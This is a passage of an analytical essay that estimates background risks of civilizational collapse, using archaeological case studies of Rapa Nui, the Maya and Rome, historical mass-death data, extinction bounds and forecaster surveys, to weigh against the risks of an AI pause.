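The connections between countries matter most for estimating c. In an earlier essay for Aeon, Kemp cited mathematical research which found that interconnected networks are more prone to random failure than isolated ones. He wrote that financial links can absorb shocks at first, but beyond some point they spread them. His historical precedent is the Late Bronze Age, when a group of trading states around the eastern Mediterranean collapsed within about a century. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024)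 quotes a warning from Kemp and his colleagues that instability in a superpower such as the United States could set off a "domino effect across borders". Penguin's online summary of his book predicts that a future collapse would probably be "global, swift and irreversible".

The network argument is a good reason to reject the assumption that countries fail independently, and the figure of 1 in 280,000 that depends on it, but it does not provide a rate. Kemp and his colleagues give Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis as examples of shocks that connections amplified. Both spread around the world, but global civilization survived them. In the BBC article, the researchers write that it is "unclear" whether today's world-system follows the pattern they found in premodern states.

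Reviewers have found Kemp's general theory weaker than his examples. Advisor Perspectives (2026) calls his history provocative but "at times overgeneralized and overwrought". One critic quoted on Book Marks' *Goliath's Curse* page says the opening section on prehistory contains much "educated guesswork", the thesis later "begins to fray badly", and the book ends with the familiar progressive views of Western academics. Resilience's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) accepts Kemp's account of elite rule and collapse but criticizes him for offering no way forward, a criticism that has no bearing on how likely collapse is.

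The charge of overgeneralizing matters most here. In Foreign Affairs, Ikenberry (2026) reviews a book that lists overreach, inequality, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership among the causes of collapse. Almost any large state has some of these problems at almost any time. Wismayer reports that signs of rising inequality preceded decline in nearly every case Kemp examined, but to use inequality as a warning sign, we would also need to know how often it rose without a collapse following.

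Kemp thinks "self-termination" is the most likely outcome for global society, but this forecast isn't an estimate of background risk either, because AI is one of the threats behind it, alongside nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered diseases. Adding it to a separate estimate of AI risk would count the risk from AI twice. His theory also gives little reason to hope that AI would make civilization safer. He thinks new technology treats the symptoms of domination and arms races but leaves the causes in place, and one future he fears is a "Silicon Goliath", in which advanced algorithms crush democracy and freedom. If he is right, g, the share of background risk that AI would remove, could be small even if c is large.

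## Checking which historical cases were collapses

Researchers have to decide which endings count as collapses before they can turn the lifespan data into a collapse rate. Many archaeologists who study individual societies think popular writers use the word "collapse" far too loosely.

*Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, collects specialists' replies to *Collapse* (2005), in which the geographer Jared Diamond argued that the Maya, the people of Rapa Nui and others helped to ruin themselves by damaging their environment. It mainly argues that a government or an elite culture usually ended while the people survived, reorganised and often moved, and that complete endings were rare. The contributors also object that stories of self-destruction treat living peoples as extinct and blame them for harm that colonisers did.

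Guy Middleton, another archaeologist, makes a related case in *Understanding Collapse* (2017), which covers societies from Old Kingdom Egypt to Angkor. He wants writers to specify what collapsed, since a dynasty can fall without much effect on the villages it taxed. The inhabitants of an empty city may have left rather than died there. Monuments are among the easiest remains to find and date, so a population that stops building them can seem to disappear.

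Given these arguments, we can check any supposed collapse by asking how much of its population the society lost, which techniques its people could no longer practise, how long the losses lasted and how much territory they covered.

### Rapa Nui

In the best-known version of the story, the Polynesian settlers of Rapa Nui (Easter Island) grew in number to about 15,000, cut down the island's palms and spent their labour on hundreds of giant statues. Famine, war and cannibalism followed in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s put the population at 1,500 to 3,000. The story therefore implies that the population fell by at least 12,000, but nobody counted it at its supposed peak.

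*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) looked for this crash in the DNA of 15 islanders, all of whom probably lived after the supposed crash and before the disasters of the 1860s. When a population shrinks sharply, later generations descend from few ancestors, which leaves correlations between different parts of their genomes. The team used these correlations to estimate how the population had changed, then simulated histories with and without a crash in the 1600s. The simulations without a crash matched best, and those in which the population fell by half or more did not fit.

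A smaller loss, such as a quarter of the islanders, remains possible. The method also estimates effective population size, a measure of genetic diversity that doesn't convert directly into a headcount. It can therefore detect a large relative fall without showing whether the island once held 3,000 or 15,000 people.

Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, tried to answer that question by estimating how much food the island could produce. The islanders grew sweet potatoes in rock gardens, where stones kept the soil moist and added nutrients. The team trained software to recognise these gardens in satellite images and found 0.76 square kilometres of them, while an earlier survey had found 4.9 to 21.1. They calculated that the gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people.

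That calculation appears to contain a tenfold error. An area of 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but the team's population estimates use 760 hectares. With 76 hectares, the same method gives a maximum of about 390 people, far fewer than the Europeans reported. Either the survey missed many gardens or the islanders got most of their food in other ways, so the result can't set an upper limit on the population.

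Critics had already raised both possibilities in Science News' *A new study challenges the idea*. Christopher Stevenson, who worked on the earlier, higher estimates, said the software had been trained on gardens near the coast and missed others on the slopes of the largest volcano. Sarah Sherwood and Jo Anne Van Tilburg had found signs of crops in inland soil so fertile that it needed no rocks.

Radiocarbon dates provide another test, because a larger population tends to leave more datable remains, but researchers disagree about the results. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (2020) identifies several declines before European contact, each lasting generations, and links them to climate and the loss of palms. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) attributes apparent declines in the radiocarbon record to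 sampling error and the way radiocarbon ages convert to calendar dates. None of its fitted models shows a collapse, but there were too few dates to tell the models apart. The genomes are stronger evidence, and they count heavily against a population loss as large as the one in the collapse story.

The islanders did live through great changes. In *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction*, Stein, Curtin and colleagues analysed plant waxes in wetland sediment and found that annual rainfall fell by roughly 600 to 800 millimetres from about 1550 and stayed low for more than a century. Over the same period the islanders built fewer statue platforms, moved their spiritual centre to a crater whose lake held water, and began awarding the powers of a chief through a ritual athletic contest. Someone counting only monuments could easily mistake these changes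 for the end of a society. The island was also deforested, though *Reassessing the role of Polynesian rats* (2025) attributes this to rats, which ate the palm seeds, as well as to human clearing.

Rapa Nui did collapse later. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped about a third of the islanders, smallpox followed, and only about 110 people remained. None of them could read the island's script, rongorongo. According to Marshall's *What really happened on Easter Island?*, a British naval surgeon who landed in 1868 found toppled statues and little more than 100 inhabitants. The population had fallen by more than 90% from the estimates made in the 1700s. Rapa Nui therefore belongs on a list of collapses, but its collapse came two centuries later than in the usual story and had an outside cause. A worldwide civilization has no stronger neighbour that could do the same to it.

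### The Classic Maya

Between about 800 and 1000 CE, people abandoned many of the great Maya cities in the southern lowlands of the Yucatán Peninsula. Rulers put up fewer and fewer dated monuments, and the last known one is from 998. Some states in the drier north rose just as the population of the south and centre fell, according to *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* (James, Carolin and colleagues, 2025).

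Chichén Itzá, one of these northern powers, became one of the largest Maya cities after the southern collapse, according to Harvard University's *Ancient Maya genomes reveal ritual sacrifice at Chichén Itzá*. *Ancient Lowland Maya neighborhoods* describes later Maya centres as having large populations and somewhat more collective government. Scribes were still writing books when the Spanish arrived. *Ancient genomes reveal insights into ritual life at Chichén Itzá* reports that DNA from people buried there resembles that of present-day Maya. Millions of people speak Mayan languages today, so McAnany and Yoffee are right that the Maya did not vanish.

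The southern losses were nevertheless severe and lasting. Live Science's *Genomes from ancient Maya people reveal collapse of population and civilization* describes DNA from seven people buried at Copán, a city on the southeastern edge of the Maya region. The researchers estimated that the region's effective population peaked at about 19,000 around 730 and began to fall around 750. Farther north, archaeologists located Chactún, one of the largest sites in the central lowlands, only in 2013 and 2014. *Archaeological landscape, settlement dynamics, and sociopolitical organization in the Chactún area* reports that the heavily modified land around it was practically undisturbed by later activity. If the inhabitants had lost only their kings, their descendants would have kept farming and building there.

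How many people died and how many moved is uncertain. Plaisance (2025), in *Ancient Maya population may have topped 16 million, Tulane research shows*, reports a new and much higher estimate of the total population. Such totals usually depend on assumptions about farm yields, or about how many people lived in each house and for how long. *Conceptualizing socio‐hydrological drought processes* points out this weakness in older estimates. Without a reliable starting figure, nobody can reliably estimate what percentage of the population was lost.

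Drought could have killed many people. James and colleagues studied a stalagmite with yearly growth layers and found eight droughts of three years or more between 871 and 1021, including one that lasted 13 years. They cite estimates that famines after crop failures in the colonial period killed 20 to 50% of the Indigenous Maya. Drought doesn't explain everything, since Chichén Itzá and Uxmal, another northern city, declined at different times relative to the dry years. James and colleagues also caution that the last inscription at a site doesn't necessarily show when people abandoned it. The last inscribed date at Uxmal is 907, but they think good water management kept the city going after its rulers stopped building monuments.

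### The western Roman Empire

The last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476. Since Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971), many historians have described the following centuries as a transformation. Germanic kings employed Roman administrators and issued laws in Latin, and the church expanded. On this view, talk of a "fall" exaggerates the importance of one political event and hides the continuity around it.

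Bryan Ward-Perkins, a historian and archaeologist at Oxford, replied in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) with evidence from everyday objects. Under the empire, even modest households used well-made pottery from distant workshops, and many had tiled roofs. In Britain, most of this disappeared within a few decades of the Roman withdrawal. Potters stopped using the wheel for nearly three centuries, builders stopped using brick and mortared stone, and coins went out of daily use. Ward-Perkins judged that the British economy was simpler in the fifth century than before the Romans came. Cattle, which had grown larger under Roman rule, became smaller again, and metalworking pollution recorded in Greenland ice fell to near prehistoric levels.

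He thinks the damage was so deep because the Roman economy was so specialised. A family that had always bought its pots from a workshop a hundred miles away had no local potter to turn to when the trade stopped.

The timing varied widely by region. Britain fell suddenly in the early 400s, Italy declined over two centuries or more, and much of the eastern Mediterranean prospered until about 600. Population is harder to judge. Cities shrank, and the city of Rome went from perhaps a million people to some tens of thousands. Archaeologists find fewer rural settlements from after the empire than from during it, but people with little durable pottery and no roof tiles leave sites that are hard to find. Some of the apparent population loss could therefore reflect poverty rather than deaths.

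The two schools disagree less than their titles suggest, because one mostly studies religion, law and ideas while the other studies material life. Ward-Perkins's material evidence is more relevant to judging whether the west collapsed. Britain clearly meets the definition of collapse, and Italy does too if a decline over two centuries counts as "fast".

### Who gained and who lost

A real collapse need not be bad for most of the people who live through it. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that early states held many of their subjects by force. They lived crowded together with their animals, ate a narrow diet of grain, caught more diseases than foragers, and often worked as slaves or bound labourers. If such a state broke up, many may have been glad to leave. Later generations remember these periods as dark ages partly because the literate elite, who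 had the most to lose, wrote the histories.

Kemp extends this argument to empires. Collapse often ended taxes, tribute and debts, and he reports that skeletons from after the Bronze Age collapses are taller and healthier. He also thinks the rise of states was far bloodier than their fall. His main example is the European conquest of the Americas, Australia and Hawaii, where up to 90% of the population died, though historians seldom count it as a collapse.

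Skeletons from Roman Europe give the argument some support. The economic historians Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten collected the heights of more than 9,000 people from the past two millennia and found in 2005 that Europeans grew taller in the fifth and sixth centuries, after their heights had stagnated under the emperors. However, height reflects how well the survivors ate. Average height can rise even after a catastrophe, because if a third of a region's people die, the rest have more land and livestock each, and their children may grow taller.

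There is evidence that some ordinary Maya ate about as well while the Classic political order was breaking down as they had before. *Profiling the diets of Classic Maya communities living in Southeastern Petén* (2026) examines chemical traces of diet in human remains from one part of the southern lowlands and finds that people there kept eating maize. A slight rise in nitrogen isotopes might mean that they ate more meat, but drier soil can have the same effect, and the rise was not statistically significant.

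The results for trade are mixed. *Northeast Yucatan hurricane activity during the Maya Classic and Postclassic periods* reports that Maya seaborne trade grew after the south emptied. Merchants on the coast may therefore have gained. In the Roman west, trade shrank, and the poor lost along with the rich because both had used traded pottery and roof tiles. Kemp accepts that Rome's fall was bad for much of the population, especially in regions that had belonged to the empire for centuries and depended on its markets.

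His comparison between the rise and fall of states doesn't settle the question of violence either. People in fifth-century Gaul or Italy lived through generations of invasion, siege and civil war. To know whether the collapse harmed them, we would have to compare their lives with how they would have lived if the empire had survived. The bloodshed of the Roman conquest is irrelevant to that comparison.

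Scott and Kemp are most convincing about early states, where a farmer whose king fell still had a field and knew how to work it. Most people today buy their food, and a modern collapse could involve nuclear weapons. Kemp thinks a collapse now would probably make life worse. His argument therefore supports counting many ancient collapses as smaller disasters, but it gives almost no reason to worry less about a future collapse.

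### Collapses missing from the record

Critics of Diamond worry about counting collapses that never happened, but the historical record also omits some that did, because a society without writing or stone buildings can disappear and leave little trace. The Casarabe people of the Bolivian Amazon built hundreds of monumental mounds between 400 and 1400 CE. *Constraining the population size estimates of the pre-Columbian Casarabe Culture* (Hirst, Singarayer and colleagues, 2025) gives the first estimates of how many people their land could have supported. Historians have no list of kings from which to date the beginning and end of a society like this, so it is unlikely to appear in a dataset of states, whether it collapsed, dispersed or changed its way of life.

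Conquest also hides collapses, since some conquered states would otherwise have collapsed later. Davidmanheim (2020), in *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations*, therefore calls conquered societies "missing data". A commenter on the post, MichaelA, compared this to saying that deaths in car accidents hide future deaths from heart attacks. The hidden deaths matter for a forecast only if car accidents become rarer. Both agreed that conquest by an outside civilization has become much less likely, which is a reason to raise the estimate of collapse risk. But MichaelA pointed out that invasions and raids helped cause many collapses, so their decline also lowers the risk. He thought this second effect could easily be stronger.

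The lifespan data even miss famous collapses. Kemp's dataset leaves out the Maya and Rapa Nui, and Ciliberti merges Rome with Byzantium, so the fall of the Western Roman Empire isn't counted as an ending.

### Recalculating the rate

Applied to the three societies, the checklist gives four results, because Rapa Nui needs two rows.

| Case | Population loss | Lost techniques | Duration | Extent | Collapse? |
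|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapa Nui, 1600s | Less than half, perhaps none | None clearly; monument building declined | More than a century of drought and change | Whole island | Probably not |
| Rapa Nui, 1860s | More than 90% | Reading the island's script | Script still unread | Whole island | Yes, with an outside cause |
| Classic Maya | Large in the south and centre, percentage unknown | Few; royal monuments ended but writing survived | Many centuries in places | Regional; parts of the north grew | Yes, in the south |
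| Western Roman Empire | Large in cities, uncertain elsewhere | Many in Britain, fewer around the Mediterranean | Centuries | Regional; the east survived | Yes, clearest in Britain |

Whether the Maya case counts as a collapse depends on how fast a collapse has to be. Individual cities could empty quickly, but the whole process took up to two centuries. If a collapse had to finish within a few decades, Britain would still count, but the southern Maya region and Italy would not.

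Each of the three societies collapsed at some point, but this doesn't show that most state terminations were collapses. These societies are famous because something dramatic seemed to have happened to them. A fair estimate would need a random sample of terminations, each judged by the same checklist.

We can still see how much the answer matters. Let f be the fraction of terminations that were collapses and τ the mean lifespan of a state. Collapses then occur at a rate of f/τ a year, and the chance of at least one within a century is

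1 − e^(−100f/τ)

This assumes that when a state ends in any other way, a successor state takes over and faces the same risk. The table below uses fractions of a quarter and a tenth as illustrations rather than estimates, though a quarter is close to the 30% of simulated states that fell to internal crises.

| Lifespans used | If every ending is a collapse | If a quarter are | If a tenth are |
|---|---|---|---|
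| Arbesman, 41 empires | 37% | 11% | 4.4% |
| Ciliberti, 168 empires | 29% | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Kemp, states in general | 26% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| Kemp, largest empires | 48% | 15% | 6.2% |

For Alexander's figure of 50% a century to be right, collapses would have to be about twice as frequent as endings of any kind were among the empires Ciliberti studied. Anyone who defends a figure that high has to argue that the modern world is much more fragile than past empires.

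However, collapses missing from the list would make the estimate too low. If a tenth of Ciliberti's empires collapsed, there were about 17 collapses in 50,000 combined years of recorded rule, or a 3.3% chance per century. If another 17 societies, each lasting 150 years, collapsed without entering the list, there would be 34 collapses in about 52,500 years, or about a 6% chance per century. The number of missing societies is invented, but even doubling the count of collapses leaves the chance well below the 29% that comes from counting every termination as a collapse.

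The risk may be lower still for a single modern country. Kemp thinks that arguably no state has collapsed in a lasting way since the colonial era. Failed states usually have a new government within a few years, partly because other countries profit from stabilising them and bringing them back into the world economy. A worldwide collapse would leave no functioning countries to do this, so modern states' record is weak evidence about the rate of global collapse.

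## Estimating the rate of worldwide catastrophe

We can't estimate the rate of global collapse from the history of states, because states have ended one region at a time. A more direct method is to count disasters by the share of humanity they killed. This still misses the dangers that matter most during a pause, because nobody has yet used large nuclear arsenals in a war or released an engineered plague.

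### Five centuries of mass deaths

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compiled a catalogue from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He compared each death toll with the world population at the time. He left out genocides because the death tolls of wars often already included them.

In 17 of his entries, at least 1% of humanity died within a decade. Eight were famines, five were wars and four were epidemics. Eleven of the 17 happened after 1500, which gives a rate of about 2% a year. With so few events, the count is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 4% a year.

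Deadlier events were rarer, and in a fairly regular way. Above a death share of 1%, frequency was roughly proportional to one over the share killed. If N(r) is the yearly rate of events that kill at least a share r of humanity, then

N(r) ≈ 0.0002 / r

This gives a rate of 2% a year for events that kill 1% of people, and 0.2% a year, or once every 500 years, for events that kill 10%. At 0.2% a year, the chance of at least one such event is 18% over a century and 5.8% during a 30-year pause.

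Steinhardt started his count in 1500 because earlier catastrophes were less likely to be recorded. The number of recorded catastrophes in every category jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Famines should have become rarer as farming improved, so the rise probably reflects better records. He found no statistically significant change in the rate from decade to decade between 1500 and 1900. Records from those centuries may still omit some early disasters, which would make his rates too low.

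The period since about 1960 has been unusually calm, so the rates may instead be too high for today. Steinhardt attributes the calm to better food production and storage, which he hopes will last, and to American military dominance, which he fears may end. But the calm is weak evidence that the world has become safer. If events that kill 1% of humanity still had a 2% chance of happening each year, there would be about a 27% chance of going 65 years without one.

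These are rates of mass death, while c is the rate of global collapse, which none of the 17 catastrophes caused. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, yet Europe's kingdoms and cities survived. To estimate c from the rate of 0.2% a year, we would need to know what share of disasters of that size would bring down governments and technical capacity nearly everywhere. That share could be higher now than in the past because countries depend on each other more.

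### Why the line can't be extended to 90%

Putting a death share of 90% into the formula gives 0.022% a year, or 2.2% a century. The data do not extend to catastrophes that large, so this is not a reliable estimate of their risk. Even the estimate for events that kill 10% of humanity, 0.2% a year, depends heavily on the fitted line, because at that rate we would expect only one such event in five centuries.

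When extended to smaller events, the line predicts that disasters killing 0.1% of humanity should happen at a rate of 20% a year, but the recorded rate is 8%. Steinhardt suggests that smaller events may be underreported, or that the true distribution is a curve. If it is a curve, the largest disasters could also be much rarer than the line predicts.

The blogger titotal shows in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a slight curve in a trend can greatly change a risk estimate extrapolated from it. Researchers found that deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks followed a clear trend across three orders of magnitude. Extending that trend by another seven orders of magnitude gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause human extinction within 50 years. If the trend bent slightly downward, the estimate would be at least a thousand times smaller.

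There is also a physical reason to expect a bend. A famine or war can kill 10% of humanity without leaving one populous region, while a disaster that kills 90% has to reach almost everyone. Engineered pathogens or the climatic effects of a nuclear war might do that, but we can't estimate how often from older disasters.

Steinhardt mentions one prehistoric event that might have come close. About 74,000 years ago the Toba volcano in Sumatra erupted, and some researchers think the human population fell by 97%. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists evidence against this. Some African climate records show no severe volcanic winter, communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most great apes show no population crash at the time. A short catastrophe followed by a quick recovery remains possible.

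### A limit on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes from the age of our species, assuming a constant annual risk. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A species with a 1 in 87,000 chance of extinction each year would last that long only one time in ten, and a species with a 1 in 14,000 chance would do so one time in a million. They conclude that the true rate is probably below the first figure and almost certainly below the second, which amount to about 0.11% and 0.7% per century. Using the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers the first limit to 1 in 870,000 a year.

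Survivorship bias could undermine this argument. Any species that studies its own history must have survived long enough to do so, however dangerous its world. The researchers tested how much this matters by modelling the time a species needs to become capable of science. The bias is small if that step can happen early by luck, because in a very dangerous world the few species that reached science would mostly have done so quickly and would look back on a short history. In the simplest model, the limits rise by less than a factor of two.

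The bias becomes severe only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. The extinction rates of other mammals, which don't depend on anyone having survived to study them, also fall below the limits.

The same evidence confirms that Steinhardt's line can't stay straight all the way to 100% deaths. If it did, the extinction rate would be 1 in 5,000 a year, and the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about 4 in a billion billion. So for the kinds of danger our ancestors faced, the frequency of catastrophes must drop far below the line somewhere between 10% and 100% deaths.

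The limit doesn't cover dangers that people have created since. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the higher limit.

Florian Jehn, who reviews research on societal collapse, thinks the record of hunter-gatherers is a poor guide even to natural dangers. He draws on the risk researcher Seth Baum, who argued in 2023 that no existential risk is purely natural, because risk depends not only on the hazard but also on how exposed people are to it and how vulnerable their way of life is. Asteroids and solar storms may strike as often as they always did, but a solar storm strong enough to wreck power grids would not have affected foragers.

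Jehn and his colleagues modelled the loss of fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery across the world's farms and found that yields would fall by 35 to 50%. Farmers would need draught animals again, and in the most industrialised regions few people still know how to work with them.

This is a strong objection to using the limit for global collapse, which hunter-gatherers could not have suffered. It is a weaker objection to the claim about extinction, because eight billion people spread across the world, some of whom still grow their own food by hand, are harder to wipe out than the small population of early *Homo sapiens*. We can therefore treat natural extinction as a negligible part of background risk, but we can't infer that civilization is safe.

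Jehn would rather learn from the complex societies of roughly the last 2,000 years. In most regions, social complexity as measured using the Seshat databank rises for a millennium or two and then levels off, so he thinks later societies are similar enough to compare with ours. But the measurements stop at the Industrial Revolution, and he admits that treating industrial society as comparable is a big assumption.

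### What age alone can tell us

A rule associated with the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's 1993 work on lifespans shows how much the reference class matters. Suppose something has existed for A years and we know nothing else about how long it will last. If we observe it at a random moment in its lifetime, the fraction of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

It will last another T years only if its total lifetime is longer than A + T. In that case, the fraction that has passed is less than A/(A + T). The chance of this is also A/(A + T), so the chance that it ends within T years is

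T / (A + T)

| What might end | Age in years | Chance of ending within 30 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world of nuclear-armed states | 81 | 27% | 55% |
| Industrial society | 250 | 11% | 29% |
| States as a form of government | 5,000 | 0.6% | 2% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The estimated chance of ending within a century is almost 900 times higher for industrial society than for the human species. These estimates are consistent, because industrial society could end without humans going extinct. It could also end without a collapse. Industrial society replaced agrarian society without one, and something more productive could replace industrial society in turn, perhaps with the help of transformative AI. The 29% estimate for industrial society therefore includes outcomes that aren't reasons to oppose a pause.

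The assumption of a random moment is doubtful, because people are more likely to ask how long their society will last when it seems to be in danger. The assumption that we know only the age is worse, because where we also know the lifespans of similar things, we should use them. By this rule, an empire that is 100 years old has a 50% chance of ending within a century, and one that is 1,000 years old has a 9% chance. Ciliberti's data on the lifespans of empires suggest about 29% for both.

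We can also derive the formula by assuming at first that every constant hazard rate, however high, is equally plausible, and then weighting each rate by the chance of surviving A years under it. This starting assumption gives a lot of weight to very high rates. Only a long record of survival makes most of them implausible, so the formula is most pessimistic about young things.

We can avoid this starting point by calculating how likely civilization's survival so far would have been at a given rate. At Alexander's rate of 50% a century, industrial society would have had an 18% chance of lasting 250 years, so its survival is weak evidence against a rate that high throughout the period. The nuclear-armed world would have had a 57% chance of lasting from 1945 until now, so its survival is very little evidence against that rate.

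### When many people could end civilization

For dangers with no historical record, a forecaster has to build the estimate from assumptions about who could cause a disaster. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, did this for a world in which many people each have the means to end civilization. Let E be the number of people or groups with such means, and P the yearly chance that any one of them uses it. Each has a chance of 1 − P of not doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilization survives for y years is

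C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

Suppose 10,000 people could each release a civilization-ending pathogen, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of doing so. A century then contains 10,000 × 100, or one million, person-years of risk, so the chance that civilization survives it is 0.9999999^1,000,000, or about 90.5%. The risk is therefore about 9.5% a century, or about 0.1% a year, even though almost everyone who could release a pathogen never does.

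When P is small, the yearly risk is approximately E × P, so the same proportional error in either number has the same effect. To gauge how large E might become, Sotos searched eight years of papers on genetic techniques and found about 180,000 names that appeared on five or more. Using that number for E while keeping P the same raises the risk to 83% a century. He accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms, and having the skill to write such papers is far from having a weapon that would end civilization.

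Nobody has measured P. titotal argues that people who want to kill everyone are extremely rare, and that a plot requiring dozens or hundreds of them is much less likely still. This argument is weaker for a pathogen that one person could make. P also includes accidents, poor judgement and mental illness, and in the model a single failure among all the people with access is enough to cause a catastrophe.

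Sotos defines the end of civilization as the loss of its ability to communicate with other stars. This definition includes collapses from which people later recover, so E × P is an estimate of c, and we still have to multiply it by L to get background risk.

The main objection to this model is that defences and motives change. Sotos counts in E only attackers who could overcome the available defences, so a good vaccine or reliable air filtration would reduce E. Better screening of people with access, or less hostility between groups, would reduce P. He doubts that defences will keep up, because attackers could switch between many pathogens and each might need its own remedy. Governments would have to decide to use each remedy in time, and it would have to reach billions of people before the pathogen did. These are good reasons to expect periods of danger, but they do not justify holding E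 and P constant for centuries.

We can see how much this matters by letting the 0.1% yearly risk in the example rise or fall by 2% a year:

| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1% | Risk over 30 years | Risk over 100 years | Risk if the trend continues forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 2% a year | 4.0% | 27% | 100% |
| Stays constant | 3.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| Falls by 2% a year | 2.2% | 4.2% | 4.9% |

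The trend makes only a modest difference over a 30-year pause but becomes decisive over longer periods, because a steadily falling risk adds up to a limited total even if people wait forever. Someone who expects defences to improve can therefore agree with Sotos about today's risk and still reject his conclusion that technical civilizations rarely last long.

### Vulnerable and fragile worlds

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a more general argument that technology will eventually create a danger of this kind. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". No one has drawn a black ball yet, but people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and they don't know which balls are left.

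He claims that if technological development continues, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent small groups from doing terrible things or solve serious problems that require worldwide cooperation, and at least some people have destructive motives. Stronger policing and effective global governance would be ways out.

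Bostrom's argument gives us a reason to expect the hazard rate to rise. To estimate the rate itself, we would have to know how many civilization-destroying technologies are left to invent and how quickly people invent new technologies. A pause confined to AI would let invention continue in biology and other fields. If advanced AI sped up invention in general, we would also reach the dangerous technologies sooner, unless AI first helped to build the institutions that Bostrom thinks we need.

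Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, proposes that civilization could fail without a black ball, because harmless technologies that depend on each other can add up to a fragile system. If a system needs all of its N parts, and part i fails with probability F_i in a year, then the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F_1)(1 − F_2)…(1 − F_N)

If a system needs all fifty of its parts to work, and each part fails at a rate of 0.1% a year, the system fails at a rate of almost 5% a year. A family farm once depended on a few things, such as draught animals and a blacksmith, and could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and if one of these fails, it can fail for every farm at once. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory.

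Manheim argues that businesses invest too little in reliability because a company can lose no more than its own value, even if its failure brings down many others. Moderate investment can even make things worse. If it prevents small failures, people may keep building complex systems on a hidden weakness until a much larger failure exposes it.

Local failures can become a global collapse only if three further conditions hold: people cannot go back to simpler technology, failures are rare enough for complexity to build up between them, and failures spread or share a cause. Manheim finds each condition plausible and names developments that would prove him wrong, such as new technology that favours robustness in every critical system or makes hidden weaknesses easy to find. Computer networks show that engineers can build resilience when they plan for it.

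Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical, and he doesn't say when it might become so. He argues that the danger grows with the number of technologies people depend on, not simply with time. A pause would add to it only if other technologies kept accumulating, and an economy that depended on advanced AI could be even more fragile. If he is right, g, the share of background risk that AI would remove, could be small or even negative for this danger.

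### What forecasters expect

Any formula for these dangers needs inputs from elsewhere, so many estimates are direct judgements. The best-known come from Ord's *The Precipice* and from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts in relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting short-term events. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, compared Ord's figures with the tournament's.

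The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This is close to permanent loss.

| Cause | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
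|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| All causes, including AI | 9% | 1% | 17% |

Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about nuclear war. For engineered pathogens, Ord's figure is about 330 times theirs, a gap that their different definitions can hardly explain. Whether background risk is large therefore depends mainly on biological risk. The superforecasters' figures on pathogens are also less reliable than their other figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers asked about pathogens only in separate surveys, outside the main tournament, because they feared spreading dangerous information.

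The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, with medians of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Much of the difference concerned AI. Subtracting the superforecasters' 2.1% for an AI catastrophe from their 9% total leaves about 7% for everything else, though the difference between two medians is only an approximation of the median for the remaining risks.

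A newer survey implies a similar risk from causes other than AI. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts about catastrophes on the same scale. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one from AI, which leaves roughly 5% for other causes. Assuming slow progress, which is the better comparison for a pause, the median chance of an AI catastrophe was 2%, and experts attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI. Together, these figures imply a risk of a little under 5% from other causes.

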